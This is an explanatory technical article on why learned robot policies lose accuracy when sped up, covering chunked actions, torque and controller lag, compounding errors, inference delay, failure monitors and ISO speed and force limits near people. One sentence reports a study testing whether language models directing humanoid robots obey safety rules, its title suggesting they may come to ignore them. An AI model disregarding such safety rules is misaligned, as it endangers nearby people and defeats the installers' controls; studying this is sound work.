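# Speed and accuracy in learned robot control, and how to detect when a policy is out of its competence

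## How a learned policy moves a robot, and what running it faster means

In learned robot control, a program learns a task from examples instead of following motions that an engineer wrote by hand. The program, called a policy, takes in what the robot senses and outputs motion commands. Policies now fold shirts, sort fruit and push plugs into sockets, usually with an arm and a gripper, but they tend to be slow. Running the robot faster can get more work out of it, but the success rate may fall, and the policy itself gives no reliable warning before a failure. Whoever sets the speed therefore needs to know how fast the policy can run and how the robot can detect, while it is moving, that an attempt is going wrong.

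### One attempt at stacking cups

In *SAIL*, Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm stack three cups into a pyramid. In each attempt, the robot repeats the same loop many times.

Cameras supply images of the table, and sensors in the arm supply its current position. A computer matches the two by timestamp and passes them to the policy. The policy predicts an action chunk, a short list of targets for the gripper spaced a twentieth of a second apart. Each target gives a position, an orientation and an open-or-close command. A second program, the low-level controller, compares each target in turn with the gripper's current position and computes motor torques that shrink the difference, sending new torques to this arm 500 times a second. Before the list runs out, the policy predicts another chunk from new images, and the arm switches to the new list and drops the rest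 of the old one.

In the same study's simulated tasks, the policy predicted actions in chunks of 32. The robot executed 8 of them, then 4 more while the computer worked out the next chunk. At 20 actions a second, a chunk covers 1.6 seconds of motion, and the robot uses about 0.6 seconds of it.

Predicting many actions together keeps the robot's motion consistent, while executing only the first part of the list, and discarding more than half of every prediction, lets it react sooner to changes (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *VLALagBench*). The number of actions executed before switching to the next prediction is the execution horizon. *vla.cpp* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) varied it for a policy that predicted 50 actions at once. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when the robot executed 16 actions per chunk, and in 19 of 50 when it executed all 50 actions before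 taking in a new image.

The loop also runs on slightly old information. *Realtime-VLA V2* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a lightweight arm, camera images were almost 90 milliseconds old on arrival and the arm trailed its commanded position by about 150 milliseconds. A faster arm moves farther during the same delay, which is one reason tracking gets worse with speed.

### Where the policy gets its skill and its pace

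The cup-stacking policy was trained on 50 demonstrations. In each one, a person moved the arm by remote control (teleoperation) with a hand-held virtual-reality controller while a computer recorded images and arm positions 20 times a second. Imitation learning then adjusted the policy's parameters until, for each recorded image, the predicted chunk was close to the motion that followed in the recording. The basic procedure penalizes only differences from the recording, so it does not reward finishing the task or finishing it quickly.

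Ranawaka Arachchige's group used a diffusion policy, which starts with a chunk of random numbers and refines it in several steps into a usable motion. Flow policies also start with random numbers, but move them towards a usable motion along a learned velocity field. Because each prediction starts with new random numbers, the same view can produce different chunks, such as one that passes to the left of a cup and another that passes to the right.

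A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a larger policy that also takes a written instruction. In the design that Wen and colleagues describe, a vision-language model encodes the camera images and the text, and another network, the action expert, turns the encoding into an action chunk. Many VLAs generate the chunk by diffusion or flow. Others predict the numbers in the chunk directly or produce the motion token by token, as a language model produces text (Jing, Nie and colleagues, 2026, *TempoVLA*). VLAs cover more tasks than a policy that learned only to stack cups, but Agia (2026) notes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that they remain highly sensitive to lighting, the shape and position of objects, and the wording of the instruction.

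All of these policies take their pace from the demonstrations, which are slow. Operators deliberately slow down to avoid mistakes because the quality of a policy depends on the quality of its recordings, as Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues (2026) observe in *VOLT*. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the slowness to hardware limits and the delay before the operator gets feedback. Limited touch is another cause. Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026), in *The Missing Touch*, compare ordinary teleoperation to working with anaesthetised fingertips, since the operator may feel the overall force but not where on the finger the contact lies.

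The policy learns the operator's slow pace from the size of the recorded steps. If the operator's hand moved two millimetres between consecutive frames, the policy learns to command two-millimetre steps, and the low-level controller moves the arm two millimetres per tick. Some of that slowness was probably needed, for example to set one cup on the rims of two others, and some was only the operator being careful, but the recording has no labels to distinguish them.

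### What "faster" can mean

Papers on fast robots use the word for at least three different changes, and only one of them is the main concern here.

**Faster computation** shortens the wait for the next chunk. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a cup pick-and-place policy on four computers whose response times ran from 111 to 3,653 milliseconds, a 33-fold range. The arm executed 25 actions at 20 per second, then stood still until the next chunk arrived. If S is the number of actions executed, Δt the time between them and L the response time, the robot gets through

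S / (L + S × Δt)

actions per second of real time. The measured rate was 17.7 on the fastest computer and 5.0 on the slowest. A 33-fold difference in computing had become a 3.5-fold difference in motion, because the arm needs its 1.25 seconds to move whatever the computer does. Success ranged from 12 to 15 out of 20 with no steady trend, though this says little about delay: the scene was nearly static, and every failure came at the moment of letting go of the cup.

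*What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a robot placing a cylinder. A method for producing the first action sooner cut the wait for that action from 0.26–0.30 seconds to about 0.1 seconds, but the whole task still took 6.6 to 6.7 seconds, compared with 7.0 to 8.3 before. Delay does more harm when objects move during it. Wen and colleagues found that when targets drifted at 10 centimetres a second in simulation, 100 milliseconds of delay lowered success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. Many systems now compute the next chunk while the arm is still executing the last one. This removes the pauses, but the images used to compute each chunk are still out of date by the time the arm executes it.

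**Faster playback** moves the arm along the same path in less time. The speed factor is the commanded speed divided by the original speed, so 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half speed. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues instead state the time per action as a fraction of the original, so their 0.2 is a speed factor of 5. An engineer can shorten the interval between the targets in a chunk, or retime the demonstrations and train a new policy on them. Jing and colleagues retime demonstrations by adding up small steps and dividing the total again. For a speed factor of 2, they combine two recorded steps into one of the same total length, and for 0.5, they split each step into two half-length ones. A cruder method skips every other action, which only roughly preserves the path. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues found that it dropped actions the task needed, such as lining up the gripper behind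 a cup before pushing it.

**A shorter path** saves time by cutting wasted motion. Kota and colleagues built a display that reproduces the robot's contact pattern on the operator's fingertip, and had people roll a peg they could not see. With the display, they used fewer, longer strokes and slipped off the peg less often, and their average time fell by 33%. A policy trained on demonstrations made with the display finished 29% faster than one trained on demonstrations made without it. It was also more reliable, needing 13 attempts to reach 12 successes, while the other policy needed 19.

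The trade-off arises mainly in faster playback, where the arm has to do the same things in less time. The realised speed-up, which is the original completion time divided by the new one, is also smaller than the commanded speed factor. *EgoSpeedUp* (Oh, Domae and Yagi, 2026) trained policies on demonstrations retimed to speed factors of 2 and 4, and measured realised speed-ups of 1.77 and 2.71 over two tasks. In the cup-stacking trials, a plain diffusion policy at a commanded speed factor of 5 achieved a realised speed-up of only 1.85 over the demonstrations.

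Waiting for the computer explains some of the gap. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, one computer needed 0.58 seconds to compute each chunk, and playing the chunk took 1.25 seconds, so a cycle lasted 1.83 seconds. Doubling the playback speed halves only the playing time, which shortens the cycle to 1.21 seconds, an actual speed-up of 1.5. Even if the arm moved instantly, the speed-up would be no more than about 3. Fumbled grasps and second tries can add further time, and some systems slow down on purpose for delicate steps.

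Realised speed-up can also mislead, because researchers usually compute it from successful attempts alone. In cup stacking, the plain policy's speed-up of 1.85 comes from a single success in ten attempts. The full SAIL system, under the same command, had a lower speed-up of 1.76 but succeeded four times in ten. Oh and colleagues warn about this problem, and in their own results the policy with a realised speed-up of 2.71 succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 57.5% for the policy at the original pace.

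### Competence at a stated speed

A situation is out-of-distribution for a policy when it is unlike those in the training data. An unfamiliar cup shape can cause this, and so can speed. Many policies take in the last few images together, and when the arm moves faster, the scene changes more from one image to the next than it ever did in the recordings. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues regard this mismatch as a more basic problem than the skipped actions. A policy can still succeed in an out-of-distribution situation, such as when a new tablecloth changes much of the image but doesn't affect the stacking.

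Users care about a policy's competence, meaning the range of tasks, situations and speeds in which it succeeds often enough for its use. Agia's close equivalent, the "operational envelope", covers tasks and environments. Speed has to be included too, because moving either faster or slower can reduce success. Jing and colleagues retimed recorded demonstrations from a simulated benchmark and replayed the motions without a policy. The replays succeeded 97.6% of the time at the original speed, 67.5% at double speed and 83.0% at half speed, even though the half-speed steps added up to almost exactly the same displacement as the originals.

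Blind replay is a harsh test because nothing corrects an error once it has begun. A policy that Jing and colleagues trained on seven speeds, with the desired speed as an extra input, did much better. It succeeded 95.0% of the time at half speed and 89.4% at double speed, against about 97% at the original speed. Its success rate still fell at both speeds, even though it had trained on them, and an ordinary policy trains on only one speed. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) concludes more generally that success at the nominal speed does not establish that a policy has kept its teacher's performance at other speeds. The statement "This policy can stack cups" is therefore incomplete, and a version that somebody can check is "It stacks these cups, on this table, at a speed factor of 1, nine times in ten."

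### Scoring a monitor

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a policy while it acts and outputs a failure score, a number meant to rise as failure becomes more likely. It uses only the observations and actions so far, and raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen alarm threshold. Agia evaluates the monitor over whole attempts. An alarm at any moment of an attempt that ends in failure is a correct detection, and a successful attempt counts as correctly passed only if no alarm sounded. An alarm on an attempt that would have succeeded is a false alarm, and a failed attempt without an alarm is a missed failure.

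Here are six invented attempts at stacking cups, with the highest score that each one reached.

| Attempt | Outcome | Highest failure score |
|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 0.9 |
| B | succeeded | 0.7 |
| C | failed | 0.6 |
| D | failed | 0.3 |
| E | succeeded | 0.2 |
| F | succeeded | 0.1 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor raises alarms on A, B and C. B is a false alarm and D is a missed failure. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then misses C as well as D. At 0.25, it catches all three failures but still raises the false alarm on B.

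To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the chance that a random failed attempt scores higher than a random successful one. In the table, the three failures (A, C and D) and three successes (B, E and F) make nine pairs. A outscores all three successes, while C and D each outscore E and F but not B. The failure therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.78. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect monitor would score 1. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so halving every score in the table would leave it at 0.78. It therefore does not measure calibration, such as whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of failure.

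AUROC also doesn't show what a monitor's ranking of attempts is based on. Suppose that fast attempts mostly fail, slow ones mostly succeed, and a monitor's score rises only with the arm's speed. Its AUROC would be very high across all attempts, but no better than guessing among attempts at any single speed.

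## Why accuracy falls when the robot speeds up

A policy that stacks cups reliably at the original speed can fail at twice that speed, even if it commands exactly the same path. The motors may lack the torque to move that fast. The hand trails farther behind its target, which puts it in positions that were absent from the training data. The arm also moves farther before each new prediction arrives, and the objects themselves may slip, swing or fly. A better low-level controller can remove most of the trailing and some of the resulting errors, but it can't strengthen the motors, make the camera images more recent or keep a loose object in the gripper.

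### Torque grows with the square of speed

Each joint motor has to hold the arm up against gravity and also move it. Sahar and Hollerbach (1984), in *Planning of Minimum-Time Trajectories for Robot Arms*, write the required torque τ as

τ = H(θ) × acceleration + C(θ) × velocity × velocity + g(θ)

where θ stands for the joint angles, H for the arm's inertia, C for the centrifugal and Coriolis effects that moving joints have on one another, and g for the torque that balances gravity. Playing the same path s times faster multiplies every velocity by s and every acceleration by s². The first term contains an acceleration and the second a product of two velocities, so both grow by s². The gravity term depends only on the arm's position and stays the same:

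new torque = s² × (old torque − gravity torque) + gravity torque

*Dynamic Scaling of Manipulator Trajectories* (Hollerbach, 1983) uses this property to check whether a planned motion stays within the motors' limits without recalculating the full dynamics. The property also implies that the velocity products keep the same size relative to the acceleration terms at every speed. Researchers had often dropped these products from their models, wrongly thinking they mattered only at high speed.

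Suppose a shoulder joint with a torque limit of 75 newton-metres (N·m) needs 30 N·m against gravity and 5 N·m for the motion. The torque for the motion grows with the square of the speed, so the total rises from 35 N·m at the original speed to 50 N·m at a speed factor of 2 and 75 N·m, the joint's limit, at a factor of 3. If gravity took 55 N·m instead, the highest possible speed factor would be 2. Recent planners still use this arithmetic. *FACTO* (2026) keeps the shape of a path fixed and adjusts its duration until the torque fits. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) subtracts the gravity torque from the torque limit, then divides the result by the inertia to get the acceleration available to an arm.

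An arm also needs torque to change speed along its path, such as when it brakes just before grasping a cup. When one joint reaches its torque limit and the others do not, the hand leaves the path, and no controller can prevent that by tracking the path more aggressively. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues removed the arm's torque limits in their simulated tests so that they would not restrict speed. The speed-ups in those tests therefore don't show how much faster a real arm's motors could move it.

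### Commands that the controller cuts short

Software can limit a robot's speed before the motors do. In *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) studied a simulated arm whose controller moves the hand at most 5 centimetres along each axis in each 50-millisecond control period. Human operators used between a third and two thirds of that allowance. If an engineer doubles the speed by combining two recorded 3-centimetre steps into one 6-centimetre command, the controller moves the hand only 5 centimetres, leaving it 1 centimetre short of its position in the training data.

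The authors retimed demonstrations of a robot moving a can, and trained a new policy at each speed.

| Speed factor of the demonstrations | Commands beyond the limit | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 92% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 87% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 72% | 1% |

To test whether the cut-off commands caused the collapse, they also merged steps only where the sum stayed within the limit. The resulting policy took about as long per successful attempt as the policy retimed to a factor of 2 (85 control steps against 83), but succeeded 96% of the time instead of 60%. This is good evidence that the limit matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a policy trained on another set of retimed demonstrations still lost 34 percentage points, even though that set broke the limit about as often and about as badly as the 1.5 set.

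Because of the same limit, speeding up an existing policy without retraining brings little benefit. When Li and colleagues multiplied the can policy's commands by 1.25, the controller shortened about three quarters of the steps in the long transport movements, which were already near the limit, but only 3% of the steps in the slow approach to the can. Almost all the extra speed therefore came in the approach and the grasp, where it was least desirable. At a multiplier of 2, successful attempts became 13% shorter and the success rate dropped by 26 percentage points.

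### The hand trails its target

Many low-level controllers behave like a spring and a damper. The spring pulls the hand towards its target with a force equal to the stiffness K times the distance. The damper resists movement with a force equal to the damping D times the velocity, which stops the hand from oscillating. If the policy supplies only positions, as most do, the damper resists the commanded movement too. For a hand following a target at a constant velocity and touching nothing, the two forces balance:

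K × error = D × velocity, so error = D × velocity / K

With a stiffness of 400 newtons per metre and a damping of 40 newton-seconds per metre, the hand trails the target by 10 millimetres at 0.1 metres per second and by 30 millimetres at 0.3. The delay is the damping divided by the stiffness (D/K), so the hand is always where the target was a tenth of a second earlier. Measured lags are similar. Yang and colleagues reported about 150 milliseconds for their lightweight arm, and *DAM-VLA* (2026) reports up to 189 milliseconds, part of which comes from updating the command only every 40 milliseconds.

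The policy in effect learns to compensate for a constant lag, but only at one speed. Suppose an operator watches the hand and closes the gripper when the hand reaches a cup, moving at 0.1 metres per second. The commanded target is then 10 millimetres beyond the cup, so a policy trained on commanded positions learns to aim 10 millimetres too far. At a speed factor of 3, the hand trails the target by 30 millimetres and the gripper closes 20 millimetres short of the cup. At half speed, the hand trails by only 5 millimetres and the gripper closes 5 millimetres past the cup. Operators usually slow down before a grasp, so the real errors are often smaller, but this is one plausible reason why the half-speed replays by Jing and colleagues failed more often than the originals.

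**A stiffer controller** reduces the lag. On their real arm, Ranawaka Arachchige's group used a position stiffness of 150 and a damping of 24.5 for demonstrations, and 300 and 34.6 for fast execution. (These gains are scaled by the arm's mass, which leaves D/K unchanged.) With position targets alone, the lag, D/K, would fall from 0.16 to 0.12 seconds. Doubling the stiffness cuts the lag by only 29% because the damping must also rise to prevent oscillation. At double speed, the hand would still trail 1.4 times as far as in the demonstrations.

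A stiff arm also presses harder when it meets something unexpected, and it reproduces any jitter in the policy's output. When Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues added noise to the commands in simulation, success fell faster with the stiff controller than with the soft one. Li's group found that a controller with twice the usual stiffness overshot on large steps, so commands had to stay below half the nominal limit to keep the original success rate.

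**A velocity target** reduces the lag. If the controller also receives the target's velocity, the damper can resist only the difference between that velocity and the hand's. At constant velocity, both the difference and the lag are zero. Hechtl, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Tracking in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this on industrial arms that had to push a cube into a hole with a margin of 1 millimetre, a task that needs gentle contact. They estimated the velocity by dividing the difference between consecutive position targets by the time between them. A person operating the arm by remote control at 60 commands per second took 5.3 seconds on average, down from 9.3 with position targets alone. For a VLA, the average fell from 7.35 to 6.05 seconds.

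**Training on reached positions** removes the allowance for lag from the data. The policy learns where the hand actually went in the demonstrations, and a stiff controller is meant to move it there at any speed. Ranawaka Arachchige's group tested the idea by replaying recordings in simulation, without a policy. Commanded positions worked better with a soft controller at the original speed, but they caused a stiff controller to overshoot during fast replay. Reached positions kept success high at increased speeds if the controller was stiff enough.

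None of these changes is safe to make underneath a finished policy without retesting it. When Hechtl and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations recorded with velocity targets and ran it on a controller without them, its performance dropped severely. *APEX* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the targets during execution according to the measured tracking error, but it removed only 41.2% of that error in replays without a policy.

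### Unfamiliar views and errors that build up

A hand that is 20 millimetres out of place also changes the next camera image. The policy then has to predict from a view unlike its training data, so its next chunk of actions may be worse and can move the hand farther out of place.

The classic analysis of this problem concerns behaviour cloning, the plain form of imitation learning that fits a policy to recorded actions. Suppose that in situations from the demonstrations, the policy takes a wrong action with probability ε at each step, and that in the worst case one wrong action spoils every step after it. A mistake on the first of H steps spoils H steps, a mistake on the second spoils H − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is then at most

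ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) ≈ ε × H² / 2

If a policy makes one mistake per thousand steps and each mistake spoils the rest of the task, a 100-step task will have about 5 spoiled steps on average. If mistakes had no after-effects, the average would be 0.1. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 a bound on this error that grows with H², the square of the number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid this growth without further assumptions, even if it can ask the expert what to do in situations it chooses.

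Speeding up affects both ε and H. Merging recorded steps reduces H, the number of steps in the task, and halving H would cut the bound to a quarter if ε stayed the same. This may help explain a surprising result from Li and colleagues, in which retiming demonstrations to a speed factor of 1.5 raised success from 62% to 72% on a task of fitting a nut over a peg. But ε measures mistakes in the situations that the demonstrations contain, and a faster arm soon gets into situations that they don't.

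Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues isolated that shift in simulation. In each of 200 trials, they reset the simulator to a moment from a demonstration, executed part of one chunk at a chosen speed, and compared the rest of the chunk with 64 fresh predictions from the new view. The reset meant that no earlier errors could have accumulated, but the rest of the chunk still matched the new predictions less closely at higher speeds. The mismatch also grew with the tracking error, so better tracking should reduce it.

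The H² bound treats each action as right or wrong, which suits chess moves but not motion commands, since a commanded position is always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the worst-case error for continuous actions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, much faster than H², even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. If an error grew by 5% at each step, a tenth of a millimetre would become 13 millimetres after 100 steps.

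Their proof constructs two systems, each with its own expert, that a learner cannot distinguish using the available demonstrations. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but not the other. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both but would imitate poorly, and any policy that imitates well must destabilise one of them. The result covers smooth policies that choose one action at a time from the current state, with no randomness or with noise that does not depend on the state. It does not cover chunked or diffusion policies, which accumulated less error in the authors' simulations. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns only from expert demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

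*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why chunks help. While the robot executes a chunk, the policy cannot react to its own small errors and amplify them. If the system is stable, those errors fade in the meantime. A controller that tracks position targets provides this stability, because two robot hands that start in different places and follow the same targets end up in the same place. For systems without this stability, Zhang and colleagues show that adding noise to the expert's actions while recording some of the demonstrations can prevent errors from growing exponentially, because the recordings then include the expert's recoveries.

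Neither analysis covers changes in speed, but the protection from the controller must weaken as the robot speeds up, because the hand needs a certain amount of real time to settle. If an error halves during each 50-millisecond action, it shrinks only to 71% of its size during a 25-millisecond action, so more of it remains when the next chunk begins.

Li's group changed the speed during one random stretch of 16 steps in about 1,000 simulated attempts for each task and policy, and measured how far the hand strayed. The success rate stayed close to normal until the deviation reached 40 to 90 millimetres, depending on the task and policy. Beyond that it dropped to between 15% and 40% and stayed there, even at larger deviations. If errors had compounded steadily, the success rate would have kept falling. The results seem more consistent with a policy that has left familiar situations and has a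 roughly fixed chance of recovering. The drop also means that a robot can tolerate one increase in speed with almost no loss of success and then fail badly after another increase of the same size.

### The next chunk arrives late

A robot that keeps moving between taking an image and receiving the chunk based on it needs enough actions left over from the previous chunk to cover this delay. In the system by Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues, the policy also takes the next few planned actions as an input, so that the new chunk continues smoothly from the old one. Let P be the number of actions in a chunk, C the number passed on in this way, and δ the time per action. The chunk has to last through the delay and the C actions:

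P × δ > delay + C × δ, so δ > delay / (P − C)

If the delay is 0.2 seconds and each chunk has 16 actions, 4 of which are passed on, the time per action δ must exceed 0.2 / 12 seconds, or about 17 milliseconds. If the demonstrations had 50 milliseconds per action, the speed factor must stay below 3. Above that, the robot runs out of actions and has to stop and wait. Chunks of 32 actions would raise the limit to 7, but the policy would have to predict much farther ahead, which is harder.

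Staying within this limit guarantees only that the motion is continuous. Accuracy can suffer even at speeds well below it, because the robot executes more actions during the delay, 12 at a speed factor of 3 compared with 4 at the original speed. If the hand moves at 0.1 metres per second in the demonstrations, it travels 20 millimetres during the delay at the original speed and 60 at triple speed. Some systems use the remaining planned actions to estimate where the arm will be when the new chunk starts. This estimate accounts for the arm's own movement, but not for changes in the scene, such as a cup that has tipped over since the image was taken.

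Delay reduces success much more in some tasks than in others. In *The Speedup Paradox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added delays to an otherwise unchanged policy in a two-dimensional physics simulator, with 1,024 attempts per setting. In a grasping task, success fell from 97% with no delay to 70% at 17 milliseconds and 22% at 33 milliseconds. In a running task, it fell only from 86% with no delay to 81% at 67 milliseconds.

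### Cheaper computation can lengthen the task

An obvious remedy for delay is to make the policy cheaper to run, for example by using fewer refinement steps to generate each chunk. The main experiments in *The Speedup Paradox* show how this can backfire. For a robot that waits while the policy computes,

task time = number of chunks × (computing time + motion time per chunk)

Reducing computation shortens the time per chunk, but the robot may need more chunks if its actions become clumsier. Suppose each chunk takes 1 second of motion, and an engineer cuts the computing time per chunk from 0.2 to 0.1 seconds. A task that needed 11 chunks used to take 13.2 seconds. If the faster policy needs 12 chunks, the task still takes 13.2 seconds.

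Wang and colleagues tested this on a real arm that picked up a cube and put it in a box. The policy was a VLA trained on 198 demonstrations. They varied only the number of refinement steps, with five attempts per setting. On a fast computer, the average successful attempt took 37.1 seconds with 10 steps, 38.6 with 7, 41.5 with 5 and 44.6 with 1. Going from 10 steps to 1 made each chunk arrive sooner, but the whole task took 20% longer. The motion also became rougher, with the average squared jerk (jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes) rising from 0.28 to 0.51.

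When they lengthened the computing time to imitate a slower computer, the best setting moved to 5 steps, which averaged 108.5 seconds, compared with 119.2 for 10 steps and 159.5 for 1. The time saved on computing made up for some clumsiness, up to a point. These averages are weak evidence, because each setting had only five attempts and failures were left out. Simulations with other policies and other ways of saving computation gave similar results in three of four combinations, where a moderate saving led to the fastest completion. In the fourth, which involved turning off a microwave, every saving made the task slower.

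The balance between speed and accuracy changes when the object is moving. In a second experiment, the arm had to grasp a cube on a conveyor belt running at 6.25 centimetres per second. Each of the 30 attempts scored two points for a firm grasp, or one point if only one finger touched the cube.

| Refinement steps | Fast computer | Imitated slower computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
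| 2 | 20 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
| 4 | 48 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| 16 | 50 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

On the slower computer, 4 steps did much better than 16, because 16 steps gave better actions but gave them too late. On the fast computer, 4 and 16 steps did about equally well. A setting tuned on a workstation may therefore be a poor choice for the robot's computer. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) recommends judging such choices by task throughput, which accounts for both speed and success.

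### Objects that slip, swing or fly

An object can slip or swing even when the hand is exactly where it should be. The time-scaling rule for torque works for the arm because its motors can push s² times harder, but an object held by friction or hanging from the gripper has no motor to supply the extra force.

For example, a robot might hold a half-kilogram bottle between two fingers, with friction supplying up to 8 newtons. Supporting the bottle's weight takes 4.9 newtons, and accelerating it upward at 1 metre per second squared takes another 0.5. At a speed factor of 2, the acceleration is four times as large and the total is 6.9 newtons, so the grip holds. At a factor of 3, the acceleration is nine times as large and the total is 9.4 newtons, so the bottle slips, even though the arm may have plenty of torque left.

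A towel or cable swings at a rate set by its length and gravity, so a faster arm doesn't make it settle sooner. An object released 5 centimetres above the table also takes about a tenth of a second to fall, whatever the speed factor. If the hand is moving sideways at 0.1 metres per second when it lets go, the object lands 10 millimetres past the release point, and at 0.3 metres per second it lands 30 millimetres past. In simulation, Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues saw their sped-up robot throw a can out of the workspace.

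The gripper also takes just as long to close when the arm moves faster, so the arm may lift too early and leave the object behind. In simulations by Li and colleagues, merging steps while the gripper was closing lowered a flow policy's success rate on the nut-and-peg task by 26 percentage points.

Better tracking doesn't solve these problems and may aggravate some of them, since a stiff controller reproduces every sharp acceleration in the plan. The fast system from Ranawaka Arachchige's group did worse than a plain sped-up policy on only one real-world task, wiping a whiteboard, where it succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and the sped-up policy in 9 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to be sure the difference is real, but the group suspects the stiff controller was the cause, because it could not adapt to sustained contact at the higher speed.

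## Collisions, damage and speed limits near people

When a fast policy misses a cup, the robot may only lose time, or it may drive the gripper into the table, the cup or somebody's hand. Suppose doubling the speed raises the failure rate from 5% to 10%, and every failure is a collision. The robot also makes twice as many attempts per hour, so it collides four times as often. Each collision has four times the energy, so the total collision energy per hour is 16 times as high.

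Rare errors add up over a working day. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. Safety standards therefore limit how fast a robot may move near people, however good its control program is.

### Energy, force and stopping distance

The kinetic energy of a moving arm is ½ × m × v². Here v is its speed and m its effective mass, the mass that a person would feel at the point of contact, including part of the arm and everything it carries. In a collision, this energy goes into compressing whatever gives way, such as skin, padding or the wall of a cup. If that material behaves like a spring of stiffness k and the struck object can't move away, the peak force F follows from setting the two energies equal:

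½ × m × v² = F² / (2 × k), so F = v × √(m × k)

Doubling the speed doubles the peak force, as does quadrupling the mass or the stiffness. Padding that halves the stiffness lowers the force by only 29%.

Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms comes down on a person's hand lying on a table. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers' association, recommends a spring of 75 newtons per millimetre to represent a hand in collision tests. With that stiffness, the arm, moving at 0.5 metres per second, produces a peak force of 274 newtons about 11 milliseconds after first contact. In that time, a low-level controller that updates 500 times a second completes about five cycles, while a policy that takes in a few images a second completes none. The installer therefore has to limit the force in advance, mainly by limiting the speed.

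After the first peak, the arm may keep pressing. The spring-like controller from the previous section has a stiffness of 400 newtons per metre and a lag of a tenth of a second. If something blocks the gripper while it is moving at 0.5 metres per second, and the target keeps moving for another 0.3 seconds, the target ends up 20 centimetres ahead and the arm presses with 80 newtons. At 1 metre per second, it presses with 160 newtons.

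To avoid contact altogether, the robot has to stop in time. It keeps moving at full speed during its reaction time t, then brakes with deceleration a:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, a gripper moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 0.15 metres before it starts to brake and another 0.06 metres before it stops. At 1 metre per second, those distances are 0.30 and 0.25 metres.

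| Gripper speed | Kinetic energy | Peak force on a trapped hand | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.13 J | 137 N | 0.09 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 J | 274 N | 0.21 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 2 J | 548 N | 0.55 m |

### Keeping the robot at a distance

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. In 2016, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 added detailed rules for robots that share a workspace with people. According to the essay *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer*, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 moved most of those rules into its Part 2 and dropped the term "collaborative robot", because whether a robot can work safely beside people depends on the whole application. At a safety conference, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots gave the example of an arm that is gentle when its gripper is empty but can do serious harm when it holds a knife (Control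 Design, *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*).

Speed and separation monitoring, one method in the standard, keeps the gap between robot and person large enough for the robot to stop. ISO/TS 15066, as reproduced by the compliance website Certifico, defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between any hazardous moving part and any person. This distance can be fixed or can vary with the situation.

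The gap between the robot and a person has to be longer than the robot's stopping distance, because the person may be moving as well. If a gripper moving at 0.5 metres per second takes 0.55 seconds to stop, somebody walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.88 metres in that time. Adding the robot's stopping distance gives a minimum gap of 1.09 metres. At 1 metre per second, the robot takes 0.8 seconds to stop and the minimum gap grows to 1.83 metres. A real installation also needs a margin for sensor errors.

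Many systems can approximate this with a few fixed steps. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests whether language models that direct humanoid robots obey safety rules based on ISO 10218-2:2025. One rule limits the robot to 30% of its maximum speed when a person is less than a metre away, and another stops it if the person comes closer than a minimum distance. Slowing an arm from 1 to 0.3 metres per second cuts its stopping distance from 0.55 to 0.11 metres.

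The slowdown protects the person, but it may also take the policy outside its competence, because the policy may never have run at 30% speed in training. Slowing down can cause failures, as it did in the half-speed replays by Jing and colleagues. An installer who relies on such a slowdown should also test the task at the reduced speed, especially if the robot might be holding something hot or fragile when a person walks up.

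### Keeping contact below a limit

Another method, power and force limiting, allows contact but limits its force and pressure for each region of the body. DGUV lists the limits that ISO/TS 15066 adopted. For both the chest and the hand, the force limit is 140 newtons when the robot clamps the body part and 280 newtons for a brief impact. The limit for the face is 65 newtons, with no higher allowance for impacts. The installer is supposed to arrange the workspace so that the robot can't reach anyone's head. Slides by Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, state that impacts to the head and neck are not allowed.

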